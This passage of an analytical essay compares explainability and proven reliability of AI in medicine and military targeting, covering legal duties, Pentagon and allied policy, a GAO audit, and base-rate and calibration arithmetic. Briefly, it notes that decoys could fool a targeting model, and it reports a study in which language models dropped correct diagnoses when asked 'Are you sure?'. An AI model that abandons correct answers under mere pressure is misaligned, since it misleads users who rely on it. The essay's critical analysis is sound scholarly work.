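In medicine, explanations are meant partly to help patients give informed consent and contest decisions. Nobody asks the people in the flagged building for consent, and they cannot correct the record used against them. They may be dead before anyone outside the headquarters sees that record. Only people on the attacking side receive an explanation, and they may prefer one that makes the attack look lawful.

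A second difference from medicine is that an enemy may try to deceive the model, for example by building decoy tanks or hiding real ones in a barn. This gives an officer an unusually good reason to want to know what the model relies on. If it relies on vehicles, a few wooden trucks could make it flag a school. The same information would be just as useful to the enemy, so an armed force has a reason for secrecy that a hospital vendor lacks. In *Stop Saying “AI”*, a survey of the many kinds of military AI, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) had to infer the likely uses of some systems because so little about them was public. Doctors can often read an independent study of a hospital program, but independent researchers seldom get to test a targeting program, and the public has to take much of what armed forces and contractors claim on trust.

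Armed forces also learn less from their mistakes than hospitals do. A hospital usually finds out whether a patient with pneumonia survived, but after an air strike the attacker may never establish who was in the building, particularly if it has no troops nearby. The United States began a programme in 2022 to track, investigate and reduce civilian harm. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the programme's meetings had stopped, staff had left or been reassigned and some funding had been halted, although federal law requires parts of the programme. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said that reorganisation had caused some of the disruption and that the Pentagon remained committed to the work.

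The main alternative to explanation is to judge a system by its record on similar cases, which is harder when feedback is poor. If nobody reliably counts the wrong targets, a targeting system's record comes mostly from tests and exercises, in which colleagues play the enemy. Poor feedback therefore makes explanations more attractive in war, but also harder to check, because researchers need known outcomes to find out whether explanations help officers reject bad outputs.

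Time is often short as well. According to Lyngaas, the retired general Michael Kurilla said that US Central Command had built a system that let it strike "over a thousand targets every 24 hours". That averages one every 86 seconds, but many people work in parallel, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a single target. The law of armed conflict has no equivalent of the FDA's stricter treatment of time-critical software. It requires whatever is feasible, and less is feasible when time is short. Some military decisions are not urgent, and a staff planning to bomb a fixed building next week could spend hours on the evidence.

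### The case for putting explainability first

*Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024), by the West Point law professor Scott Sullivan, argues that the law of armed conflict already assumes that commanders can explain their attacks. The legality of an attack often depends on the reasons a commander can give for it, and a commander who relies on an opaque model may not have them.

Sullivan grants that AI may be better than people at telling soldiers from civilians when the distinction depends on status, such as membership of an army, but he sees more difficulty when it depends on conduct. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but the US Navy's legal handbook states that international law does not define direct participation and that combatants must make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available. Sullivan argues that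 an officer can hardly make that determination without knowing what facts the AI's output was based on.

He considers proportionality harder still. A system may estimate civilian harm well, but the military advantage of destroying a bridge depends on the rest of the campaign and can change in a day. Germany has declared that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. If an opaque system weighed the harm against the advantage, the commander would not know how it had done so and would lose control of the judgement. Sullivan similarly argues that, when taking precautions, a commander cannot easily verify a target without knowing what information led to it and how the system weighed it.

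Sullivan is convincing that the commander needs the information behind a recommendation, but it is less clear that the commander must also know how the model weighed it. An analyst could attach the drone images and intercepted messages to the recommendation, and the commander could judge them while the model remained opaque. That would work if the model had picked out a building with trucks in its yard, but not if it had picked out a man because of a faint pattern in several thousand phone records, which no commander could judge by reading them. Sullivan's demand is strongest in cases like the phone records, where a faithful explanation is also likely to be hardest to get.

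His argument about proportionality may instead support the conclusion that commanders should weigh harm against advantage themselves. He suggests that this weighing may be impossible to program, and if so, explaining how a program did it would not make the result acceptable. The article does not discuss which kinds of explanation would meet the legal standards, or what an officer should do about an explanation that is unfaithful to the model. The philosopher Nathan Wood objects to the whole demand for explanation because, he argues, proven reliability can serve the same purpose.

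Sullivan believes that governments have been moving away from explainability. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began a programme on explainable AI, which it called essential if soldiers were to "appropriately trust" their machines. But the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and other countries adopted in 2023, does not mention explainability. He attributes the shift to the success of generative AI and to a belief that more accurate models must be harder to explain. He may overstate the shift, since the declaration also calls for training so that the people who use or approve a system understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make sound judgements in context and resist automation bias. For many of the duties in the Protocol, this understanding is more useful than an explanation of one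 output.

### What the official texts require

Most official texts, only some of which are binding, require people to understand a system well enough for their role but do not define "well enough".

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under the "traceable" principle, relevant personnel should "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", with methods, data sources and documentation that others can inspect and audit. A force could satisfy this with good documents and training, without explaining any output. IBM's *防衛分野における「責任あるAI」原則の実装*, a Japanese-language guide for defence organisations, takes much this approach, recommending curated data sources, a catalogue of models with readable records about each one, and clear notice to users that they are dealing with an AI system.

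The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is stronger because it is an order within the department, though it is not a statute. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas points out that it does not define what is appropriate. The directive also requires technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This means that the responsible people must be able to explain the technology and its data. A weapon could meet this requirement without explaining why it selected a particular vehicle.

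The directive applies to weapon systems, so it may not cover the officer's program, which only draws a box round a building. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. It says this would require a new definition.

The directive's wording may change. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described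 the update as pending in late July, and the 90 days ended on 3 September.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 emphasized speed. It declared that the department would become an "AI-first" fighting force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In a speech the same month, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The 2020 principles remain in effect, but they include no guidance for officials on what to do when understanding a system properly would delay it.

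NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "explainability and traceability", which requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review and validation by NATO or its members. The principle is a political commitment and creates no legal duty. NATO reaffirmed it in a revised strategy in 2024, though Sullivan complains that the revision set no goals for achieving it.

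Britain's policy goes somewhat further. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) states that relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems "and their outputs", and that designers must build in the means of understanding them. But it acknowledges that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully, and it allows an audit of either the system or its outputs if that satisfies those accountable. A later internal rulebook, JSP 936 (2024), tells the ministry's staff how to apply these principles. Neither document gives outsiders a right to enforce the principles.

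Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has recommended a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". This condition concerns a weapon's effects, meaning what it will hit and when, so thorough testing and tight limits on where and how long the weapon operates might satisfy much of it even if the model inside stayed opaque.

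No treaty of this kind exists. A UN group of government experts has been drafting non-binding elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, built around "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and was due to report to a conference in 2026. In April 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called on states to adopt a treaty to prohibit and regulate such weapons. Decision-support systems raise separate questions, which states discussed in informal UN exchanges that June. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those talks, stated that armed forces are already using AI in decisions about whom to target and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

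### How the Pentagon carries out its principles

The American texts rely heavily on documentation, training and oversight, so their effect depends largely on whether the Pentagon provides them. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included tools that identify targets and process surveillance. GAO surveyed an official from each project about six "tenets" of responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo.

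Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, KJZZ reported. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, which is a good sign if it means the teams had checked for them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets came in a memo, not a department instruction. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, some were at an early stage, and the answers came from people describing their own work. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because a commander who cannot understand a model depends on someone noticing when it starts to fail.

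The office responsible for the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and did not expect to fill the rest. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that the department's working council stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Four parts of the department said they had problems during that period that joint discussion could have eased. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the vacancies. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report appeared.

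A month earlier, on 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, had held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three research bodies. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, they warned that a human's approval may not amount to control. One witness, Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, said it was difficult to reconstruct afterwards how a system had arrived at a recommendation.

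Keeping records would solve part of that difficulty. If a force stores the input, the model's settings and the exact version used, even after retraining the model, an investigator can run the case again and see whether the same box appears round the same building. From a log of what the officer had on his screen, and for how long, the investigator could also tell what the officer could have checked. None of this requires an interpretable model, though it would not reveal why the model produced the score.

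A post-hoc method might suggest why, which could help engineers correct the fault. But it would be poor evidence about the officer, because the law judges him on the information he had at the time. An explanation generated for the inquiry months later cannot show that his decision was reasonable.

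## What an algorithmic output is evidence for

Whether the officer acted reasonably depends partly on how strong a score of 0.90 was as evidence. Philosophers, doctors and patients have likened a learned model's output to an instrument reading, a statistic about a class of cases, a witness's statement, a colleague's second opinion and an expert's testimony. The choice of comparison matters most when the user disagrees with the output, because each one implies something different about what she should do.

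### Instruments, statistics and witnesses

One patient in the interview study *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* said that a program's advice to implant a defibrillator would be "just data", like the reading from a heart monitor or a blood test. A doctor who gets a surprising blood result checks that the sample came from the right patient and repeats the test. If a program's output is a reading like these, she should also check the program's inputs, and a military officer should check the sensor and the date of the image the program analyzed. Rerunning the program is less useful than repeating a blood test, because most scoring programs return the same output for the same input, even when that output is wrong.

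Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, objects that people have reasons to rely on an instrument that they lack for a deep neural network. A mercury thermometer works through a known physical process, and a computer simulation follows a procedure informed by theory. Nobody can give a comparable account of a neural network, so its users have to fall back on its past performance, which Duede thinks is not enough by itself. Training can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave very differently in use, and their opacity makes it hard to weed out the bad ones. (Computational reliabilists, who hold that a well-tested process can justify belief even if it is opaque, put more faith in the record.)

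A more modest view is that the output is only a statistic about a group. A score of 0.30 would mean that about 30% of the patients whose data resemble this patient's died. A doctor who knows only that figure has good reason to worry more than if it were 3%. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* holds that "no individual‐case inference follows" from a model's performance across a test population. Taken literally, that would rule out much of medicine, since the results of drug trials also come from groups. A doctor who disagrees with the score should ask what sets this patient apart from the rest of the group.

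If we treat the output as testimony, we can also ask whether the source was in a position to know. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis in social epistemology (the study of how people gain knowledge from one another), proposes modelling AI systems as if they were human witnesses, though it accepts that the vocabulary we use for humans does not literally apply to them. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* that opaque systems do not fit the widely accepted account of trust among scientists.

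A language model, unlike a scoring program, can answer questions about its output, but its answers may be weak evidence. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports a test of ten language models on written patient cases. Asking "Are you sure?" without giving new clinical information lowered the models' overall accuracy, because they abandoned more correct diagnoses than incorrect ones. A doctor who disagrees with a model should therefore check its claims against outside evidence instead of asking it to think again.

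### Second opinions and expert authorities

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) examine the proposal to use diagnostic programs in place of a second doctor. They argue that when two doctors disagree, each opinion has equal weight, so each doctor should become less confident, and the two can settle the matter by exchanging reasons. A program offers no reasons that a doctor could challenge. If its diagnosis differs from hers, she has to either adopt a diagnosis she cannot confirm or reject it without being able to explain why.

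Kempt and Nagel's solution is a "rule of disagreement". If the program confirms the doctor's diagnosis, she doesn't need to do anything more, but if it differs too much, she should ask another human doctor. Faced with such a disagreement, an officer who followed the rule would ask a second analyst to assess the building. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that a doctor who sees the program's diagnosis first might fit her own to it, so they suggest a program that only reacts to the doctor's diagnosis.

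In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand dispute the asymmetry in this rule and argue that the burden of proof is the same whether or not the doctor and the program agree. How much this matters depends on whether the doctor and the program make the same mistakes. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the program is right 90% of the time and the doctor 85%, and that their errors are independent. They agree in 78% of cases, and only about 2% of those shared answers are wrong, so it seems sensible to accept them without further checks. But if the program learned from doctors who tend to make the same mistakes as this one, more of the shared answers will be wrong, and the rule will not catch any of them.

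In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting melanoma, some clinicians likened a program to a more expert colleague, and others to a peer or a less expert one. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave general practitioners hypothetical patients and advice from a validated cancer risk calculator. On average, the doctors gave equal weight to their own judgement and the calculator's estimates, which would be too little weight for the calculator if its estimates were much more accurate than theirs.

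*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses the term "artificial epistemic authority" for a system that is much better placed than its user to reach the truth in some field. On a view Lange calls AI preemptionism, the user should replace her own reasons with such a system's output. The argument is that if the system's track record is reliably better than hers, mixing in her own judgement will tend to make her less accurate.

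Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, consider a milder case, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm disagree about a skin lesion with about equal confidence. According to Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Grote and Berens think deferring to the algorithm would seem reasonable, since it probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But they also warn that because an opaque diagnosis is hard to assess, it may undermine the clinician's own authority. Pozzi and her co-authors object that deference can lead to overreliance, and that a doctor who defers may be unable to give the patient reasons for the treatment.

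The track-record argument is also weaker than it seems. In the earlier example, the program is right 90% of the time and the doctor 85%. When they disagree, the program is right only 61% of the time, because many of its mistakes are among those cases. If the doctor had to choose immediately, she should still side with the program, but if she has time, the 39% chance of error is a good reason to look for more evidence first.

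Lange rejects preemptionism and thinks the output should add to the user's reasons without replacing them. He thinks users should defer to a recognised authority unless one of four conditions holds: the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has relevant evidence the system probably did not consider. The officer who knows that a food wholesaler uses the same trucks has evidence of this last kind. Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities and thinks rigorously validated programs for reading medical images come closest. An officer who cannot see independent test results for a targeting program has much less reason to treat it as an authority.

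Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) object to the whole comparison with experts, arguing in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) answer a similar objection by saying that the analogy was meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also think that something can be both an instrument and an expert. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that people do not usually treat calculators or maps as authorities, but that many now treat generative AI as one, for example when it summarises a consultation.

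Lange's approach seems the most defensible because it lets a user take a good system seriously without disregarding what she knows. But it does not specify how much weight she should give a particular output, which depends first on how common the condition is.

### The same detector in a ward and in a war zone

Suppose a detector flags 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and passes over 90% of non-cases (its specificity). A hospital uses it to screen 1,000 ward patients for a blood infection that 20% of them have. An armed force uses an equally accurate detector on the phone records of 1,000 men in a district, 1% of whom are fighters.

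| | Ward | District |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 10 |
| Others | 800 | 990 |
| True cases flagged (90%) | 180 | 9 |
| Others flagged (10%) | 80 | 99 |
| All flags | 260 | 108 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 180/260 = 69% | 9/108 = 8% |

The bottom row is the positive predictive value. If prevalence is the share of people who are true cases, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

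A flag is nine times as likely for a true case as for anyone else (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by nine in both places. The odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4 on the ward and from 1:99 to 1:11 in the district. After a flag, the patient is likely to be infected, but the man is still very likely to be a civilian, so the flag should carry far less weight in a decision to attack him. For nine in ten of the district's flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

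The example also shows why an undefined "error rate" can mislead. The detector misclassifies 10% of the men in the district (99 civilians and one fighter), but 92% of the men it flags are civilians. To interpret an error rate reported for a targeting system in Gaza, a reader has to know which of these two quantities it describes.

A hospital can usually estimate prevalence from laboratory results, but an armed force may have to guess. If 5% of the men were fighters, 32% of the flags would be correct, but if only 0.1% were fighters, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. Prevalence also depends on whom the force decides to screen. If analysts submitted only men whom a drone had filmed near a mortar, a much larger share of the flags would be correct. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same as in testing, which may not hold if, for example, the fighters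 change how they use their phones.

### Calibration, test data and independence

A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. An image classifier typically converts its final totals into positive scores that add up to one across the possible labels. That step does not guarantee that 90% of the buildings given a score of 0.90 for "military" are military. To measure the probability, testers have to check what many buildings with scores near 0.90 actually were. If 350 out of 500 were military, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of about 70% for similar buildings. A language model's statement that it is "90% sure" needs the same kind of test. Likewise, comparing the dermatologist with the algorithm at equal confidence is fair only if both are well calibrated.

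Good calibration is not enough. A program that gave every patient the hospital's average death rate would be perfectly calibrated for the hospital as a whole, but it would not help doctors decide who needs intensive care. Calibration can also fail when a program is used in a new setting. If testers had calibrated the detector's scores on the ward, where one case in five is positive, those scores would greatly overstate the probability of a positive case in the district.

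The test data therefore have to resemble the case at hand. Developers normally test a model on cases drawn at random from the same pool as the training data, and a good result there is little evidence of how the model will perform on a different pool. Duede adds that in many fields unusual cases are common as a group, even though each kind is rare. A test set can contain many unusual cases and still miss the kinds that come up when the model is used.

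The inputs also have to be current and come from a reliable source. A pneumonia score may rest on a blood-oxygen reading from before the patient got worse. A drone image may be three days old, and the trucks it shows may have left the yard since. Unless the program is designed to lower its score as the image ages, the user has to make that adjustment.

Users can easily overlook whether an output adds anything to the evidence they already have. Khosrowi and Finn argue in *Can generative AI produce novel evidence* that generative AI can provide at least "higher-order evidence", meaning evidence that other evidence for a claim exists. This helps somebody who lacks the other evidence much more than somebody who already has it. If an analyst believes that a building is an ammunition depot because a database lists it as one, and a program that draws on the same database flags the building, the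 flag does not confirm the analyst's belief, because if the entry is wrong, both the analyst and the program will be wrong.

When a doctor and a program agree, the risk their agreement implies can depend heavily on whether they used the same evidence. Suppose each puts a patient's risk of death at 30%, and 10% of similar patients die. If both relied on the same chart, the estimate should stay at about 30%. If they used separate evidence that was independent given whether the patient will die, the combined risk is about 62%. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes combining a clinician's probabilities with an algorithm's by adding them and rescaling the total, which amounts to averaging them. This method ignores independence, so it gives 30% in both cases.

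In the district, if a second, equally accurate detector with independent errors also flagged a man, the probability that he is a fighter would rise from 8% to 45%, so he would still more likely be a civilian. The errors of learned models may not be independent. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* contrasts a clinician's errors, which are particular to her, with a model's, which affect whole subgroups of patients at every institution that uses it. A patient assessed by the same program at two hospitals has therefore not received two independent opinions.

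A doctor may also be reassured by other clinicians' agreement without knowing why they agree. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, one clinician had decided not to give a patient fluids and felt reassured on seeing that most clinicians had done the same. That is sensible if the others judged for themselves, but if they were all following the same habit, their agreement adds little evidence that the decision was right.

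### From probability to action

Even a well-measured probability does not settle what to do, because some mistakes are worse than others. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has a disease and H the harm of treating someone who does not. If p is the probability that the patient has it, treatment does more good than harm on average when

p > H / (B + H)

Suppose an antibiotic does 19 times as much good to an infected patient as it does harm to a healthy one. Giving the drug is then justified when the probability of infection is above 5%, so a flag that is right 8% of the time is enough. For an operation that harms a healthy person three times as much as it helps a sick one, the threshold is 75%, so a flag that is right 69% of the time is not enough.

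People can agree about the facts and still disagree about the treatment. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, a history of bleeding in the gut and chronic kidney disease. A fictional program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely. The clot is not in dispute, but the studies are mixed, the guidelines leave room for discretion, and the patient is worried after bad experiences with such drugs. Neither another scan nor better calibration would resolve the disagreement. A second doctor could say what she would do, but the right treatment also depends on how much the patient fears another bleed.

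A program that recommends a treatment, instead of only predicting an outcome, relies on somebody's judgement of how to weigh benefits against harms. Funer (2022), in *Accuracy and Interpretability*, argues that accuracy is enough for some clinical decisions, but that others require extensive insight into the output because they involve value judgements. That seems right, although the doctor may only need to be told what the program maximises, as with the cancer treatments ranked by survival.

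The formula is much harder to apply to an attack. A patient may benefit from the treatment that might harm her, and she can usually refuse it, but a civilian flagged by mistake gains nothing from being killed. An armed force that attacked every man flagged in the district would kill 99 civilians and nine fighters. Even with the ward's figures, 80 of the 260 dead would be civilians. A commander could make the formula permit either attack by claiming a large enough benefit. The legal presumption of civilian status in case of doubt is meant to restrain such reasoning, but it sets no numerical threshold. The proportionality rule does not supply one, because it concerns incidental harm to civilians in an attack on a lawful target, not the chance that the target himself is a civilian.

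The kind of evidence may matter as well as its strength. In a standard example from legal philosophy, 1,000 people watch a match but only 400 have paid. The chance that any given spectator sneaked in is 60%, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely than not. Yet most people think it would be wrong to hold a spectator liable on that figure alone. One explanation is that the figure would be the same whether or not the spectator had paid, whereas a ticket inspector's report, though it might be mistaken, depends on whether the spectator paid.

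The same distinction applies to the men in the district. A man who is 25 and lives near a front line would still be 25 and live there if he were a civilian. Footage of him firing a mortar is evidence about what he himself has done. A learned model can combine both kinds of evidence into one score, and if the model is opaque, a commander cannot tell how much each kind contributed. A faithful feature attribution could show the commander that a high score rested mostly on the man's age and address.

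Commanders have to accept some risk of error, because they could never attack if they could not act on probabilities. Even footage can mislead, and people know how far to trust it only from experience with other footage. One could argue from this that all evidence is statistical in the end, but it doesn't follow that membership of a suspicious class is enough to justify killing someone. It may be enough to justify watching him, since this would harm him far less than an attack if he is a civilian, and could produce evidence about his own conduct.

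Doctors routinely treat individuals on the basis of statistics about similar patients, and this is usually easy to defend because the patient stands to benefit. It is harder to defend when a hospital denies a patient its last intensive-care bed because people like her tend to die. Any error then harms her, while the benefit goes to someone else.

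## Whether proven reliability can replace explanation

The calculations for the ward and the district used the detector's error rates but did not depend on how it worked. If a doctor can judge from error rates how much weight to give a flag, she may not also need an explanation. Several philosophers of medicine hold a view like this. It seriously challenges the demand for explainable systems because they agree that doctors need good grounds for relying on a program, but think tests can provide them.

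### Programs compared with drugs

Doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London compared opaque programs with such treatments. His argument runs roughly as follows:

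1. Doctors may use a treatment if careful trials show that it helps patients, even if nobody knows how it works.
2. Careful tests can also show that an opaque program helps patients.
3. Opacity is no worse in a program than in a drug.
4. Doctors may therefore use a well-tested opaque program without an explanation of its outputs.

London also warns that when people value explanation above careful testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted, and progress is delayed" (quoted in Theunissen and Browning, 2022, *Putting explainable AI in context*). His warning concerns fields where doctors know little about causes, and the harm arises only if the explainable model is less accurate. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so the harm may often be small.

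The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients, whereas a test of a program often measures only how many of its outputs are correct. Unlike a drug, which acts directly on the body, a program affects patients only through a doctor, who may ignore its output or trust it too much. High accuracy on stored cases is therefore more like a promising laboratory result than a successful drug trial. An equivalent trial would compare patients whose doctors had the program with patients whose doctors did not, and hospitals have run such trials for only some opaque systems.

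Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a more general version of the argument, which they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the person who holds it can't say why the process works. Most people, for example, reliably recognise their friends' faces without being able to say how. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can likewise be justified in trusting a program's recommended chemotherapy dose because the program is reliable.

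They mean more by "reliable" than a high test score. According to Buijsman, Durán's indicators of reliability include formal methods, performance metrics, the competence of experts and the research culture behind the system. To establish reliability in practice, according to Theunissen and Browning, developers test the program on data they did not use for training, compare it with competing and earlier models, and consult experts throughout the design.

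Expert knowledge can rule out a program that tests well. A program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test set, but it would not count as reliable, because experts have good reason to deny that facial structure indicates criminality. This makes the theory more plausible, but it also shows how much the theory depends on knowing what a model uses. Experts can object to faces as evidence because they know that faces are the input. They would not have objected to photographs as evidence of horses, so they could have missed that the model relied on the copyright tag.

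Buijsman distinguishes being justified in believing an output from being justified in using the system. Durán and Jongsma may be right about belief, but a hospital also has to consider who is harmed by the system's errors and whether patients can object. Sune Holm argues that validation alone seems insufficient even by the standards of evidence-based medicine.

### Where a good record falls short

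A system's record of success covers only the conditions it was tested in. Theunissen and Browning describe a Google program that detected diabetic eye disease with about 90% accuracy on well-lit, perfectly centred photographs. In real clinics, many photographs were dark, blurred or off-centre. The program did much worse on them or could not read them at all, and it became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

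A reliabilist can reply that nobody had shown the program to be reliable in those clinics, so the case calls for better testing. This seems right, because the nurses could have understood how the program graded a good photograph without knowing that it would fail on a blurred one. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, also needed broader testing even though people understood how they worked. They had been tested in a predominantly white community, and they often overestimated oxygen levels in patients with darker skin.

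Conditions can also change after a test. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an algorithm from the medical-records company Epic to predict which patients would rapidly deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible while hospitals knew almost nothing about the disease, but no longer acceptable eight months later, when the virus, the patients and the best treatments had all changed. A claim of reliability therefore has to include the date of the test and a plan for retesting.

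Even a current record of reliability does not show that a particular decision is right. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines that the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient. A nurse asks why, and someone answers that it was good to leave it there because the best surgeon made the decision. The surgeon's record was a reason to expect good decisions before the operation, but the sponge is much better evidence about this one. A reliabilist can accept this, since reliabilism does not require a doctor to ignore what she can see. But she may not know whether the program has already taken her evidence into account. She can often find out from a list of its inputs, but not if the input was a scan and she wants to know whether the program registered a particular shadow on it.

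The pneumonia model that classed patients with asthma as low-risk is a harder case for both sides. London points out that the model was accurate. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Theunissen and Browning conclude that neither an accuracy score nor a post-hoc explanation would have helped the doctors. A feature attribution would have correctly shown that asthma lowered the risk score, but it could not have shown the role of aggressive treatment, because no single input represented it. The doctors needed to know that the model predicted outcomes for patients who receive the usual care for people like them.

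They are right about what the doctors needed, but they underrate the explanation. Someone has to notice that asthma lowers the score before anyone will ask why, and an accuracy test would not have led anyone to ask, because the model was performing well. The case also counts against relying on accuracy alone. If a hospital had used the score to decide who could go home, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that made their scores accurate.

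An accuracy figure can also hide value judgements. Theunissen and Browning describe a friend whose doctors had removed her cancer after a gruelling course of chemotherapy. A program predicted that another round would make the cancer significantly less likely to return. The doctors pressed her to accept, but they could not tell her how developers had trained the program, which cancers it was best at or when anyone had last evaluated it. The program's accuracy also had no bearing on how she should weigh a lower risk against more months of misery. This is one anecdote, and the doctors might have pressed her just as hard on the strength of a published trial. A reliabilist could say that the program only made a prediction and that the choice remained hers. That is a good answer if doctors treat the output as a prediction, but these doctors acted as though it had already settled what she should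 do.

Other philosophers argue that people are owed reasons however good the results are. Buijsman collects several versions of this argument. Vredenburgh thinks people need explanations to present their interests and to hold others to account for mistakes. Chan holds that a doctor who respects a patient's dignity must be able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation. Lazar holds that those who use AI to exercise power over others owe them explanations as a condition of democratic legitimacy. These arguments would apply even if every outcome stayed the same, so better accuracy cannot answer them. But, as with informed consent, a patient can be owed reasons for a treatment without being owed an explanation of how a model computes its output.

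### Explaining the institution or justifying the decision

Theunissen and Browning think the debate between accuracy and post-hoc explanation leaves out what doctors most need, which they call an institutional explanation. This is an account of what the makers were trying to achieve, whose advice they took, which values shaped the design, how the system performed in real clinics, and when its next audit is due. In a comparison they borrow from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a surgeon's consent form reassures a patient only because she already trusts the training, licensing and peer review behind the surgeon. They argue that an accuracy score or a heat map similarly means little to a doctor who has no reason to trust the people who produced it.

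This goes beyond a model card because it covers the conduct of the makers and the hospital as well as the system's properties. The nurses would have learned from it that the eye program was trained on ideal photographs. Its weakness is that the people who write it usually want the system to sell. A company can write a reassuring account of its safeguards as easily as it can design a polished screen. The account is therefore much more useful if outsiders can check it, which armed forces seldom allow.

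Babic and colleagues propose instead that people should justify the decisions they make with AI. Like Hatherley and colleagues, they separate what led to a decision from what counts in its favour, and they call these motivating and normative reasons. In their example, John gives blood because the donation service will test it and tell him whether he has an infection. This motivating reason doesn't justify donating, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. They think post-hoc methods are meant to provide motivating reasons but don't, while a justification needs only normative reasons, which people can give without examining how the model works.

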